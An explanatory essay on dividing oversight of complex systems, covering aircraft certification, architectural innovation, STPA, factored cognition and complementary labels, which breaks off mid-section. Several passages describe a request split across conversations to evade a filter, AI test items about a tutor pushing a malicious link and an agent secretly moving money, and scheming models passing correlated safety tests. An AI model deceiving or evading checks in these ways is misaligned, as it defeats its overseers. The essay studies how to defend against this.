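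The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command, including how it might fail. The FAA cannot delegate review of a system safety assessment until it has checked the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour. It also individually approves the employees who receive delegated authority, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The duty to disclose addresses withheld information more directly than any change to how reviewers share what they know, but it still depends on the manufacturer's honesty.

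New safety rules took longer. In August 2024 the FAA issued a rule that made its requirements for system safety assessments more consistent across an aircraft's systems, including flight controls. An advisory group had recommended much of the rule in 2001, and in 2019 the Joint Authorities team had urged the FAA to hurry. The rule mainly benefits new designs. When a manufacturer updates an old design, the Changed Product Rule can still let unchanged parts meet earlier standards. Another 2024 rule requires aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards across a company.

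An expert panel set up under the 2020 Act reviewed Boeing's safety culture and reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees. Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had made interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. The panel also found that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors and to pilots' views. Because the panel reviewed culture and procedures, its findings are only indirect evidence of whether Boeing and the FAA would now notice that new software had made an unchanged sensor dangerous.

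## Engineering firms that keep people who understand the whole product

Experienced engineers can overlook a new connection between familiar parts, as Boeing's did with the unchanged sensors on the 737 MAX. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) offers an explanation by separating component knowledge, which is about a product's individual parts, such as the motor and blades of a fan, from architectural knowledge, which is about how the parts work together.

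Suppose a company that makes large ceiling fans decides to make a portable fan. It still needs a motor, blades and a speed control, but the size of the motor now affects how large the blades can be, and the weight of the housing starts to matter. Henderson and Clark call this an architectural innovation because it changes the links between the parts but keeps the basic idea behind each part. A switch to central air conditioning would change both, and any fan maker would recognize it as a major change.

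### Five generations of one machine

Henderson and Clark studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that help print circuits on computer chips. An aligner holds a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shines light through it. Chip makers may repeat this up to 20 times for one chip, and each layer must line up with the last.

Over two years, Henderson and Clark collected the costs and sales of every aligner development project from 1962 to 1986. They interviewed more than 100 people and sent them written histories to correct. The basic technology hardly changed over those 24 years, but manufacturers rearranged it four times.

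| Generation | How it prints the pattern | Leading maker's share of sales | An earlier leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner | Mirrors project the mask's image | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
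| Second stepper | Larger lenses, with separate alignment for each area | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares cover all sales up to 1986, when the second steppers were still new. In nearly every case, the established firm had invested heavily in the next generation but had little success with it.

Kasper supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, when it introduced the first one that could also work in proximity mode. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets the gap only has to separate the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up. In proximity mode, it must hold the mask at exactly the right height, and parallel to the wafer, during the exposure. How well it does this depends on how it fits into the rest of the machine. Kasper's designers changed the old mechanism only slightly. It wasn't accurate or stable enough for proximity mode, and customers rarely used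 that mode.

When customers complained, Kasper blamed wafer-processing errors, which it believed had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners. A Kasper team later examined Canon's proximity aligner and concluded it was a copy of their own. They had judged it by the criteria they used for contact aligners, so they didn't notice its redesigned gap mechanism.

Other firms made similar mistakes. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how the individual components of scanners and steppers would improve, but they missed how better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would together favour steppers. GCA, too, at first called Nikon's stepper a copy. Its engineers struggled to understand why Nikon's machine performed better, because Nikon had changed how the optics fitted into the rest of the aligner. GCA had organised its engineers by component, and few of them were responsible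 for how the components fitted together.

### Why experienced engineers looked in the wrong place

Henderson and Clark argue that a firm's organisation gradually comes to reflect its product. Once an industry settles on a standard design, engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together and instead improve each part. A fan maker might have a motor group and a blade group that meet every week because those two parts affect each other. The people who design the speed control learn to ask about the motor's torque and ignore its materials.

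These habits save time, and eventually nobody needs to remember the reasons for them. But they can outlast the design they suit. After an architectural change, the motor and blade groups will still meet every week but may discuss the wrong things.

In the 1970s, engineers at one carmaker used their traditional methods to design a bonnet in a new, lighter steel. In tests, the bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations. The engineers then discovered that no one quite knew why their methods worked well for ordinary steel.

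The aligner histories show in detail how skilled people can misread a new design. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Henderson and Clark chose an industry with several examples and interviewed people who already knew which firms had failed. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and several rapid changes of top management.

Henderson and Clark studied designers, but overseers organised by component could plausibly have the same difficulty. Suppose one reviewer of an AI assistant checks its memory, and another checks a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The filter reads one conversation at a time, which was enough when the assistant forgot each conversation. After an update lets the assistant remember, a user can spread a dangerous request over several conversations. The first reviewer finds the memory accurate, and the second finds that the filter works as well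 as before. If their tests and meetings all date from the older product, neither has a reason to try such a request.

### Firms that know more than they make

Some firms avoid this problem by employing people who understand the parts it buys from others. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) examine aircraft engine control systems. They conclude that firms whose products combine many technologies need to understand more than the parts they make, because some technologies advance faster than others and parts can affect one another in unpredicted ways. With this knowledge, a firm can act as a systems integrator, coordinating specialised suppliers and making their parts work together.

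*Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (Prencipe, 2004) draws on the same research and describes the three largest makers of aircraft engines as companies A, B and C. In the 1980s, digital electronics began to replace the hydraulic and mechanical devices that controlled engines. Company C bought its control systems from suppliers and had little in-house expertise in electronics. It was slower than its rivals to recognise the shift, and then had trouble fitting the new systems into its engines.

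Company C caught up by building its own knowledge of digital electronics and setting up long-term research partnerships with universities. Its engineers could then specify what they wanted, compare designs and test what suppliers delivered. They wrote the core engine-control software themselves, but only set the requirements for the simpler software that checks signals and communicates with the aircraft. The company held patents on how control-system components work, though it made none of them.

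Gearbox technology had been stable for 20 years and seemed to need less attention, so Companies A and C left designing and producing external gearboxes to specialised suppliers and greatly reduced their own involvement. In the 1990s the Boeing 777 required engines with far more thrust than before, and the increase in size created problems that neither the engine makers nor their suppliers could manage. The gearboxes in A's and C's new engines had faults. In one case, poorly lubricated bearings seized, and two airlines had to ground their Airbus A330s. Company B, which used a supplier from its own industrial group, had no such trouble. Company C's technical director told Prencipe, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!"

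Company A's failure is the more surprising because its development team worked in the same place as its supplier's, and the supplier had a financial stake in the engine. Prencipe concludes that even close partners need a minimum of knowledge about each other's parts. A study of three companies can't establish how much knowledge is enough, but this case suggests that having specialists work in the same place does not by itself make up for a missing integrator.

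Keeping this knowledge takes time and money, though Prencipe gives no figures. Engine makers limit the cost by varying how much of the control system they develop themselves. For one engine they may only write the requirements, and for the next they may do most of the development so that their engineers don't lose the skill.

Some products don't need an integrator. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) proposes that the right kind of coordination depends on how fast the technology changes and how predictably the parts interact.

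| | Predictable interactions | Unpredictable interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow change** | Buy standard parts on the market (personal computers) | Integrator leads independent suppliers (cars) |
| **Fast change** | Integrator leads independent suppliers (new medicines) | Tight control, often within one firm (mobile phone systems) |

A computer maker can combine parts from many suppliers because standard connections determine in advance how the parts will interact. A carmaker can't rely on such standards, because a car's noise and vibration depend on the body, chassis, engine and transmission together, in ways that engineers don't fully understand. Suppliers can improve their own parts, but the carmaker needs people who know how the parts affect one another and can reorganise the work for a new model.

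Brusoni and Prencipe illustrate this scheme with examples but don't test it. The scheme is also easier to apply in hindsight. The gearbox looked like a standard part until the engines grew, and by then two of the three companies had lost the people who might have noticed the difference.

### How often organisations resemble their products

The computer scientist Melvyn Conway argued in 1968 that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. If two teams never talk, their parts are unlikely to work together. Researchers call the general idea the mirroring hypothesis. It predicts that people whose parts of the product depend on each other will have ties, such as regular communication or a common employer.

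*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies. Of the 50 that looked for mirroring in firms and industries, 70% found strong evidence of it, 22% found it in part and 8% did not find it. Mirroring is common because it lets people focus their limited attention on the colleagues whose work affects their own.

Another 64 studies examined how well firms performed. Mirrored organisations did well in 21 of them. They did badly in six, mostly because they missed an architectural innovation, as Kasper did. In ten studies, firms did badly because they had divided the work into separate modules before they understood how the parts affected one another. Ford, for instance, failed after moving quickly to hand the design and testing of car modules to suppliers. Hyundai moved more slowly and seemed to be succeeding.

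In 20 studies, firms used partial mirroring, which usually meant keeping knowledge of more parts than they worked on, as the engine makers did with control systems. All 20 studies reported good results. But Colfer and Baldwin point out that researchers often choose successful firms to study, which weakens this evidence. Firms that tried the same approach and failed may be missing.

Open collaborative projects, mostly in software, are the main exception: 10 of 18 studies of them found no mirroring. The leading developers often contribute to many modules, and people with no other ties can work on connected parts because digital tools show them what others are doing.

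Such groups can still write software that divides into separate modules. In *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin compared matched pairs of products, one from a loosely organised group and one from a tightly organised group. The loosely organised group's product was more modular in every pair. In the tightly organised group's product, a change to one component could affect up to eight times as many others as in its counterpart. A project can therefore have separate modules without confining each person's knowledge to one of them.

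### STPA, a hazard analysis that starts from the whole

An integrator who understands the whole product still has to decide where to look for danger. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a procedure for doing this. It treats safety as a control problem, so analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether or not any part is broken.

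In a hypothetical one-way road tunnel, a sensor measures particles in the air. When the level is too high, a controller speeds up fans that blow exhaust fumes towards the exit. An operator watches the traffic on cameras and can close the entrance.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, here deaths and injuries. They also name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses, such as people being surrounded by smoke or fumes.

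They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. In the tunnel, commands go from the operator to the entrance barrier and from the controller to the fans. Feedback goes from the cameras to the operator and from the sensor to the controller.

The third step is to list unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "speed up the fans", they might write:

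| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | Fumes build up around drivers |
| The controller gives it in the wrong circumstances | Smoke from a fire blows over stopped cars |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The fans speed up after drivers have already fallen ill |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The fans slow down before the fumes have cleared |

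Finally, analysts work out scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose a lorry catches fire behind stationary traffic. Smoke raises the particle level, so the controller speeds up the fans, which drive the smoke over the people in front. The sensor, controller and fans all met their specifications, but the controller had no information to distinguish smoke from exhaust or locate the cars. The designers could add heat and traffic sensors, or let the operator take control of the fans.

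In an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the components one at a time and work out how each could fail and what would follow. They would probably find the danger of a dead sensor or a jammed fan, but they could more easily miss the fire scenario, because no component fails in it.

Comparisons of the two approaches give mixed results. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both to a car's collision-avoidance system and found similar results. Leveson has described a trial more favourable to STPA, in which the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, had experts apply several methods to a nuclear plant design. Only those using STPA found a scenario that, unknown to the analysts, had already occurred. The test was demanding, but it concerned a single event, and the account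 comes from Leveson, who invented STPA.

STPA can take a lot of work. For a system with 50 commands, analysts must consider 200 questions in the third step alone, each in many circumstances. The method also doesn't produce probabilities, so a team needs another way to decide which scenarios to deal with first.

The results also depend on the analysts. STPA helps them use their architectural knowledge, but they must have some to begin with. If they leave the operator out of the diagram, they won't ask what the operator can see. If nobody on the team knows that fans can spread smoke over stopped cars, the second row of the table may stay empty.

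Researchers have started to apply STPA to AI. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, used STPA and FMEA on text-to-image products. They found hazards in how several models worked together, in how people used the product and in how development teams dealt with one another. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a proposed safety argument for an AI agent working inside a company, and found possible causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. These studies show that analysts can use STPA on AI systems, but not that it prevents more failures than other methods.

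### When AI writes the hazard analysis

AI could reduce the work STPA takes by drafting the lists. In a 2024 study cited in Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026), about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote needed expert correction. Newer models would probably do better, but Siddique is more concerned about hazards missing from the draft, because a reviewer who reads the draft first may never think of them.

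Siddique calls this narrowing the competence shadow and gives four causes. The draft suggests what kinds of hazard to consider. Checking it takes time the reviewer could have spent looking for other hazards. Reviewers who think of a new hazard may doubt themselves because the AI system didn't list it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

Siddique turns this into a formula. The chance that the final analysis contains a given hazard is

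a + (1 − a) × s × h

where a is the chance that the AI system finds it, h is the chance that a person working alone would find it, and s is the fraction of that person's ability that remains after the four effects. Siddique supposes that the effects leave 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% respectively, and multiplies them to get an s of about 10%. If a is 65% and h is 85%, the AI system and the reviewer together find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the person would have found alone. With these figures, the AI system would have to find about 84% by itself to avoid making the analysis worse. (Siddique gives 74%, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

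Siddique chose these numbers as illustrations and did not measure them, and some may exaggerate the problem. For example, the 30% figure assumes that a reviewer who spends 30% of the time looking for new hazards will find only 30% as many, but people probably find the most obvious hazards early. Siddique cites better evidence for the general concern from a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities, though the task wasn't hazard analysis.

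The order of work may matter more than the exact numbers. If engineers finish their analysis first and then ask an AI system what they have missed, its suggestions can only add to their list. With the same values for a and h, and some allowance for suggestions that the engineers reject or that follow their thinking, Siddique estimates they would find 90% of the hazards. This works only if the engineers have enough time for the first analysis. Managers may be tempted to cut that time once they see how quickly AI can produce a draft.

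## Programming relays and book summaries built from fragments

Factored cognition means solving or checking a large task by splitting it into small parts for different people. It starts from the hope that nobody will need to understand more than their own part, whereas aircraft engine makers pay for engineers who do. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone should be able to do one part without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics.

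AI researchers became interested in this because they expected AI systems to do work that no person could judge. Someone who can't assess a 500-page research report may still be able to check one calculation in it. If some people check the small pieces and others check how they fit together, together they could assess the report even though none of them understands all of it.

Paul Christiano and others proposed iterated amplification, a way to train AI systems that uses this principle. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI assistant, each of which takes one sub-question. Developers train a new assistant to give the same answers as this team, then repeat the process with copies of the new one. If each team uses two copies, the assistant trained after ten rounds stands in for a tree with about a thousand (2¹⁰) questions at the bottom. The method can work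 only if hard questions can be split into easier ones.

### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research non-profit, tested this with people. From September to November 2018 it ran a relay in which each participant worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone new. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems solved by writing programs. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A participant working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical puzzle in the relay.

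The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. On another puzzle, their answer was off by 0.00000001. The longest relay had 41 participants and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

Hand-offs worked best when the notes contained a clear next step. One participant recalled a puzzle that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. On other turns, the same participant opened ten pages of notes and had time only to read them. Ought found it helpful to simplify the notes for the next person, write tests for finished parts, and keep a list of tasks that showed which ones were ready to start.

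Participants solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but the organisers thought the result was largely inconclusive. Some participants might not have solved the puzzles alone either, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Many took too few turns to learn how to hand over well. The relays also averaged only about 70 minutes per puzzle (47 hours in total), so participants would have had to be nearly as efficient as one person working alone to solve most of them.

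Ought also ran sessions in which participants answered reading-comprehension questions by splitting them into sub-questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours of work. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

### Judging an argument one step at a time

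Overseers more often need to check work than produce it, and checking might be easier to divide. Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

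With the most favourable settings, the judges rejected 24 of 25 false claims, but also 14 of 24 true ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, which makes the method look better than it probably is. With other reasonable settings, accuracy was 59%.

Some of the errors occurred because the relevant context was spread throughout a review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. This seems to fit the supporting quotations, which called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The review as a whole suggested that they were immature adults and mentioned that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear.

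Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. Another false claim said a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was spreading despite a ban in China. The reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but the reason was its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation can directly show that something is absent. Under one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice missing evidence. Ought expected larger trees and written objections to help, but had not yet tested either.

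### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried the idea on a much larger task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise whole novels. The labellers, who supplied the training data, didn't have to read the novels. Wu and colleagues estimate that reading them would have made each piece of data more than 50 times as expensive.

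A program cuts a book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarises the joined text. This repeats until one summary covers the book. If each step shortened the text tenfold, a 200,000-word novel would shrink to 20,000 words, then 2,000, then 200.

A passage from the middle of a novel can confuse a reader who hasn't read the beginning, so Wu and colleagues also gave the model its earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as would fit. The model could use these to identify a character from an earlier chapter, but only if they mentioned that character.

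Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries and chose the better one in each pair. Wu and colleagues trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions to reward the first. Labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries.

In the final test, two labellers read the whole of each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated model-written ones from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but the model's were significantly worse on average.

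Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step, because errors from every level ended up in the final text. Someone who had seen only the step scores would have overestimated the system. This is a strong reason to test a system end to end even when every part seems good.

Some errors came from a lack of context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level, who compares one summary with the summaries below it, would have no reason to object. A reader who doubts the claim can still trace it down the tree to the original passage and read on from there.

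A tree of summaries can also lose information without anyone making a mistake. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details that hint at growing love or resentment. Each is too minor to include in a chapter summary, but together they form a major theme. This is a weak-sign failure, as in the case of the three specialists who each correctly returned a pass, and it can also happen when auditors summarise their results.

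GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can take in a whole novel, so they no longer need the tree to summarize one. Anyone who wants to check the summary still has to read the book or rely on a person or model that has.

### Is finding the split the hard part?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues, as a blunt intuition rather than a settled view, that people who have worked in companies should expect factored cognition to fail. Companies have strong financial reasons to divide mental work well, yet they often do it badly. They lack people who can coordinate the work and good interfaces, the points where one person's job can end and another's begin.

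In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a contract expert would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. People supervising an AI system can be in the owner's position, since they know what they want but lack the system's expertise.

Wentworth adds that the successful experiments used tasks that were easy to split, and fixed the split in advance. If finding the right split is the hard part, those experiments avoided it. The book summaries fit this description, since a simple program divided the text by length. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of how language models break up problems, likewise finds that splits designed by people suit tasks with a known process. Programmers, for example, have learned from years of experience how to divide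 software development into design, coding and testing. But a fixed split can't adapt to an unusual case.

Much of the disagreement is about whether copies of an AI system would have the same problems as employees. Some researchers replied that economists blame many inefficiencies on employees' different interests, while copies of one assistant could share a goal. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

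Another reply is that developers only have to work out a good procedure once for every copy to follow it, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each employee. Wentworth accepted this point, but thought proposals relying on it should make it central and test it on people first. Wentworth was less persuaded by the reply that a tree of AI assistants could be far larger than any company, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

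An engineer who sided with Wentworth said that ten people can design a better product than one, but only if they keep explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps heavily. This fits evidence that engineering firms did well when they knew about more parts than they made. It counts against the strictest form of factored cognition, in which each person knows only one part.

Wentworth's examples are mostly about producing work, and checking it could be easier. For example, someone can verify a list of separate facts one at a time. But the film-review judges only had to check arguments, and they also had trouble with missing context. Wentworth's argument therefore seems strong against the hope that most difficult tasks will split cleanly, but much weaker against splitting tasks whose structure people already understand.

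### Splits that lose the question

Language models can now propose the split themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had been least confident and had it divide each into subtasks, about nine on average. The model answered all the subtasks, asked people for help with the roughly one-fifth where its confidence was below 80%, and then combined the answers.

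| Task | People alone | With the question split |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts by web search | 45% | 55% |
| Questions about long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions | 0% | 18% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8% |
| Detecting deception (three tests) | 57%, 17%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The method helped when a question consisted of facts that people could look up one by one. It did badly on science questions that required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, which the participants, who weren't experts, lacked. Their unaided score on those questions may have overstated their knowledge, because the correct answer was always listed first and they chose the first option unusually often.

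In the deception tests, GPT-5-mini strayed from the question. In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments, answered them all confidently and didn't ask people for help.

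Reviewers could answer all those subtasks correctly and still miss the deception. Each deception test contributed fewer than ten questions, so the exact percentages mean little, but the subtasks show what went wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious parts highlighted.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger follow-up with 3,957 questions. This time the model, a Google Gemini model, had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was used. The accuracy of these answers rose slightly, from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with the question split into subtasks.

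But on questions that the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. For every 1,000 questions, people working alone would correct about 130 of the model's errors, compared with about 80 for people given subtasks. The overall score rose because people agreed with the model more often when it was right, which adds little to oversight. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9% on one set.

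One likely reason is that people were mostly reviewing the model's work. On a set of questions about different cultures, it had already answered 96% of the subtasks. Siddique's competence shadow predicts this kind of effect, in which a draft narrows what a reviewer thinks of. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison is observational, so the subtasks may not have caused the whole decline.

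A second AI model would have been a less independent check than a person. The errors of the two AI models in the study had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. (A correlation of 0 would mean that one's errors said nothing about the other's, and 1 that they always erred on the same questions.)

### Correct parts that share a weakness

Shared errors are also a problem when people combine parts that have each passed a check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next AI model is safe. Someone must then combine many studies into one estimate of the probability that the model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every study is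 correct and no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 50% chance of scheming. An honest model would always pass each of ten tests, while a scheming model would pass each one a third of the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 3¹⁰ chance of passing all ten, or about 1 in 59,000. A model that passes them all therefore has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of scheming.

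Now suppose that all ten tests rely on one assumption about how AI models behave, that there is a one-in-ten chance this assumption is false, and that a scheming model will pass every test if it is. The probability that a model with ten passes is scheming is then about 1 in 11. Adding ten more tests that rely on the same assumption would hardly change this. A reviewer assigned to any one test could confirm that the researchers had run it properly and reported it accurately, so the problem appears only when someone asks what the tests have in common. OPERA's physicists had a similar problem because thousands of neutrino measurements depended on one badly connected cable.

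AI agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, human reviewers may share biases, and studies can use the same methods. Some of these links are easy to spot, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Comparing the studies in pairs would miss this dependence.

Existing methods for dividing oversight don't deal well with the problem. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges a disputed step. Debate is simplest when the answer follows from a chain of logical steps, because the answer is sound if every step is. But evidence about a model's safety usually comes as probabilities, and whoever combines them has to know how they are related.

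Some of the parts may also remain hard to judge. A reviewer might have to decide how much an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about a much more capable one. Experts could disagree about that even if they agree on every measurement. Splitting the assessment still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

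As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI agent design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, which would show how much information those studies had preserved. People would then have fewer studies to check and combine. Choosing the most important existing studies would also reduce the work, but people would have to trust the agent that chose them. Bowkis and colleagues present these as research proposals, and also recommend testing whether AI agents can combine evidence about correlated events.

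For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes keeping the task whole and having each specialist rule out answers within one field.

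## Specialists who can say only what is wrong

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of judgment a complementary label, meaning one that identifies a wrong answer but not the right one. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed training AI systems on such labels because people can give them without searching a long list for the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama) uses them to measure how often an AI system is right on questions that no single person can answer.

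Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. With four diagnoses, for example, the specialists might cover the heart, cancer, digestion and the nerves. For every question, a program picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is theirs. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary label.

### Turning "no" into an accuracy figure

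Let q be the share of "no" questions on which the AI system avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. This share is higher than the system's accuracy because the system can avoid that answer and still be wrong. With four options, the specialist rules out only one of the three wrong answers.

Let A be the system's true accuracy. Reliable specialists never rule out a right answer. They rule out a wrong answer with probability 1/(K − 1), because the random choice of specialist makes each of the K − 1 wrong options equally likely to be the one they reject. So

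1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If K is 4 and q is 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Of 1,000 "no" replies, 100 would have ruled out the system's answer. Each of those 100 errors represents three on average, so the system probably made about 300 errors.

Multiplying the errors also multiplies the effect of chance, so a team needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels to match the precision of ordinary ones. In the example, it needs about 3.9 times as many, or 386 for every 100 ordinary labels. With 16 possible answers and a system that is right 20% of the time, it would need 71 times as many.

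Yin and colleagues also combine both types of label in a weighted average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate. With four specialists, 400 questions should produce about 100 "yes" replies and 300 "no" replies. At 70% accuracy, the 300 "no" replies are worth about 78 ordinary labels. Adding them to the "yes" replies reduces the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) from 4.6 percentage points to 3.4, a useful but modest gain. At this ratio the "no" replies are never worth more than the "yes" replies, so the method matters most when specialists can rule answers out but can't confirm them.

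### Tests with simulated specialists

In their experiments, Yin and colleagues used tests with known answers and generated the replies that perfect specialists would have given, instead of asking real ones. The results therefore show whether the statistics work, but not whether real specialists can do the job.

They tested two small OpenAI models on multiple-choice questions. Each estimate in the table averages three runs. The "no" estimates used 300 labels per run, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimates used the same number of ordinary labels and K − 1 times as many complementary ones.

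| Test | Possible answers | Accuracy on the full test | Estimate from "no" labels | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| MedQA-USMLE (medicine) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4 | 59.5% | 59.2% | 65.1% |
| MATH-MC (mathematics) | 5 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 44.9% |
| MATH-MC with step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 80.4% | 83.9% |

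The "no" labels are less dependable than the averages suggest. On MMLU-Pro, a single run with 300 "no" labels had a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for 300 ordinary labels. Estimates that combined both kinds of label were off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone.

Two further tests were closer to how professionals divide their work. The first used *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025), in which a model reads a Japanese company's annual report and names its industry from a list of 16. On the original set of about 500 reports, the "no" labels gave an accuracy of 10.8%, but the standard error of 16.5 points makes that figure useless. On a larger set of 3,269 reports, accuracy was 26.6% with the "no" labels, 21.7% with ordinary labels and 22.6% with the two combined.

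The second test used medical abstracts in five categories, from *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification* (Schopf, Braun and Matthes, 2022). The estimates agreed well, at 68.8% from "no" labels, 70.4% from ordinary labels and 69.7% from both. But a third of the abstracts belong to the category "general pathological conditions". The simulation supplied a specialist for this category, although a cardiologist, a cancer specialist, a neurologist and a gastroenterologist might all truthfully say that such a case wasn't theirs.

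### Choosing better agents with weaker labels

An accuracy estimate can also guide the design of an AI system. Yin and colleagues tried this with ADAS and AFlow, two programs that search for good ways to organise a language model's work. Each program proposes a workflow, scores it on a set of questions, and uses the score to propose a better one. Scoring normally requires the right answers, but here the programs had only complementary labels for 88 to 120 questions.

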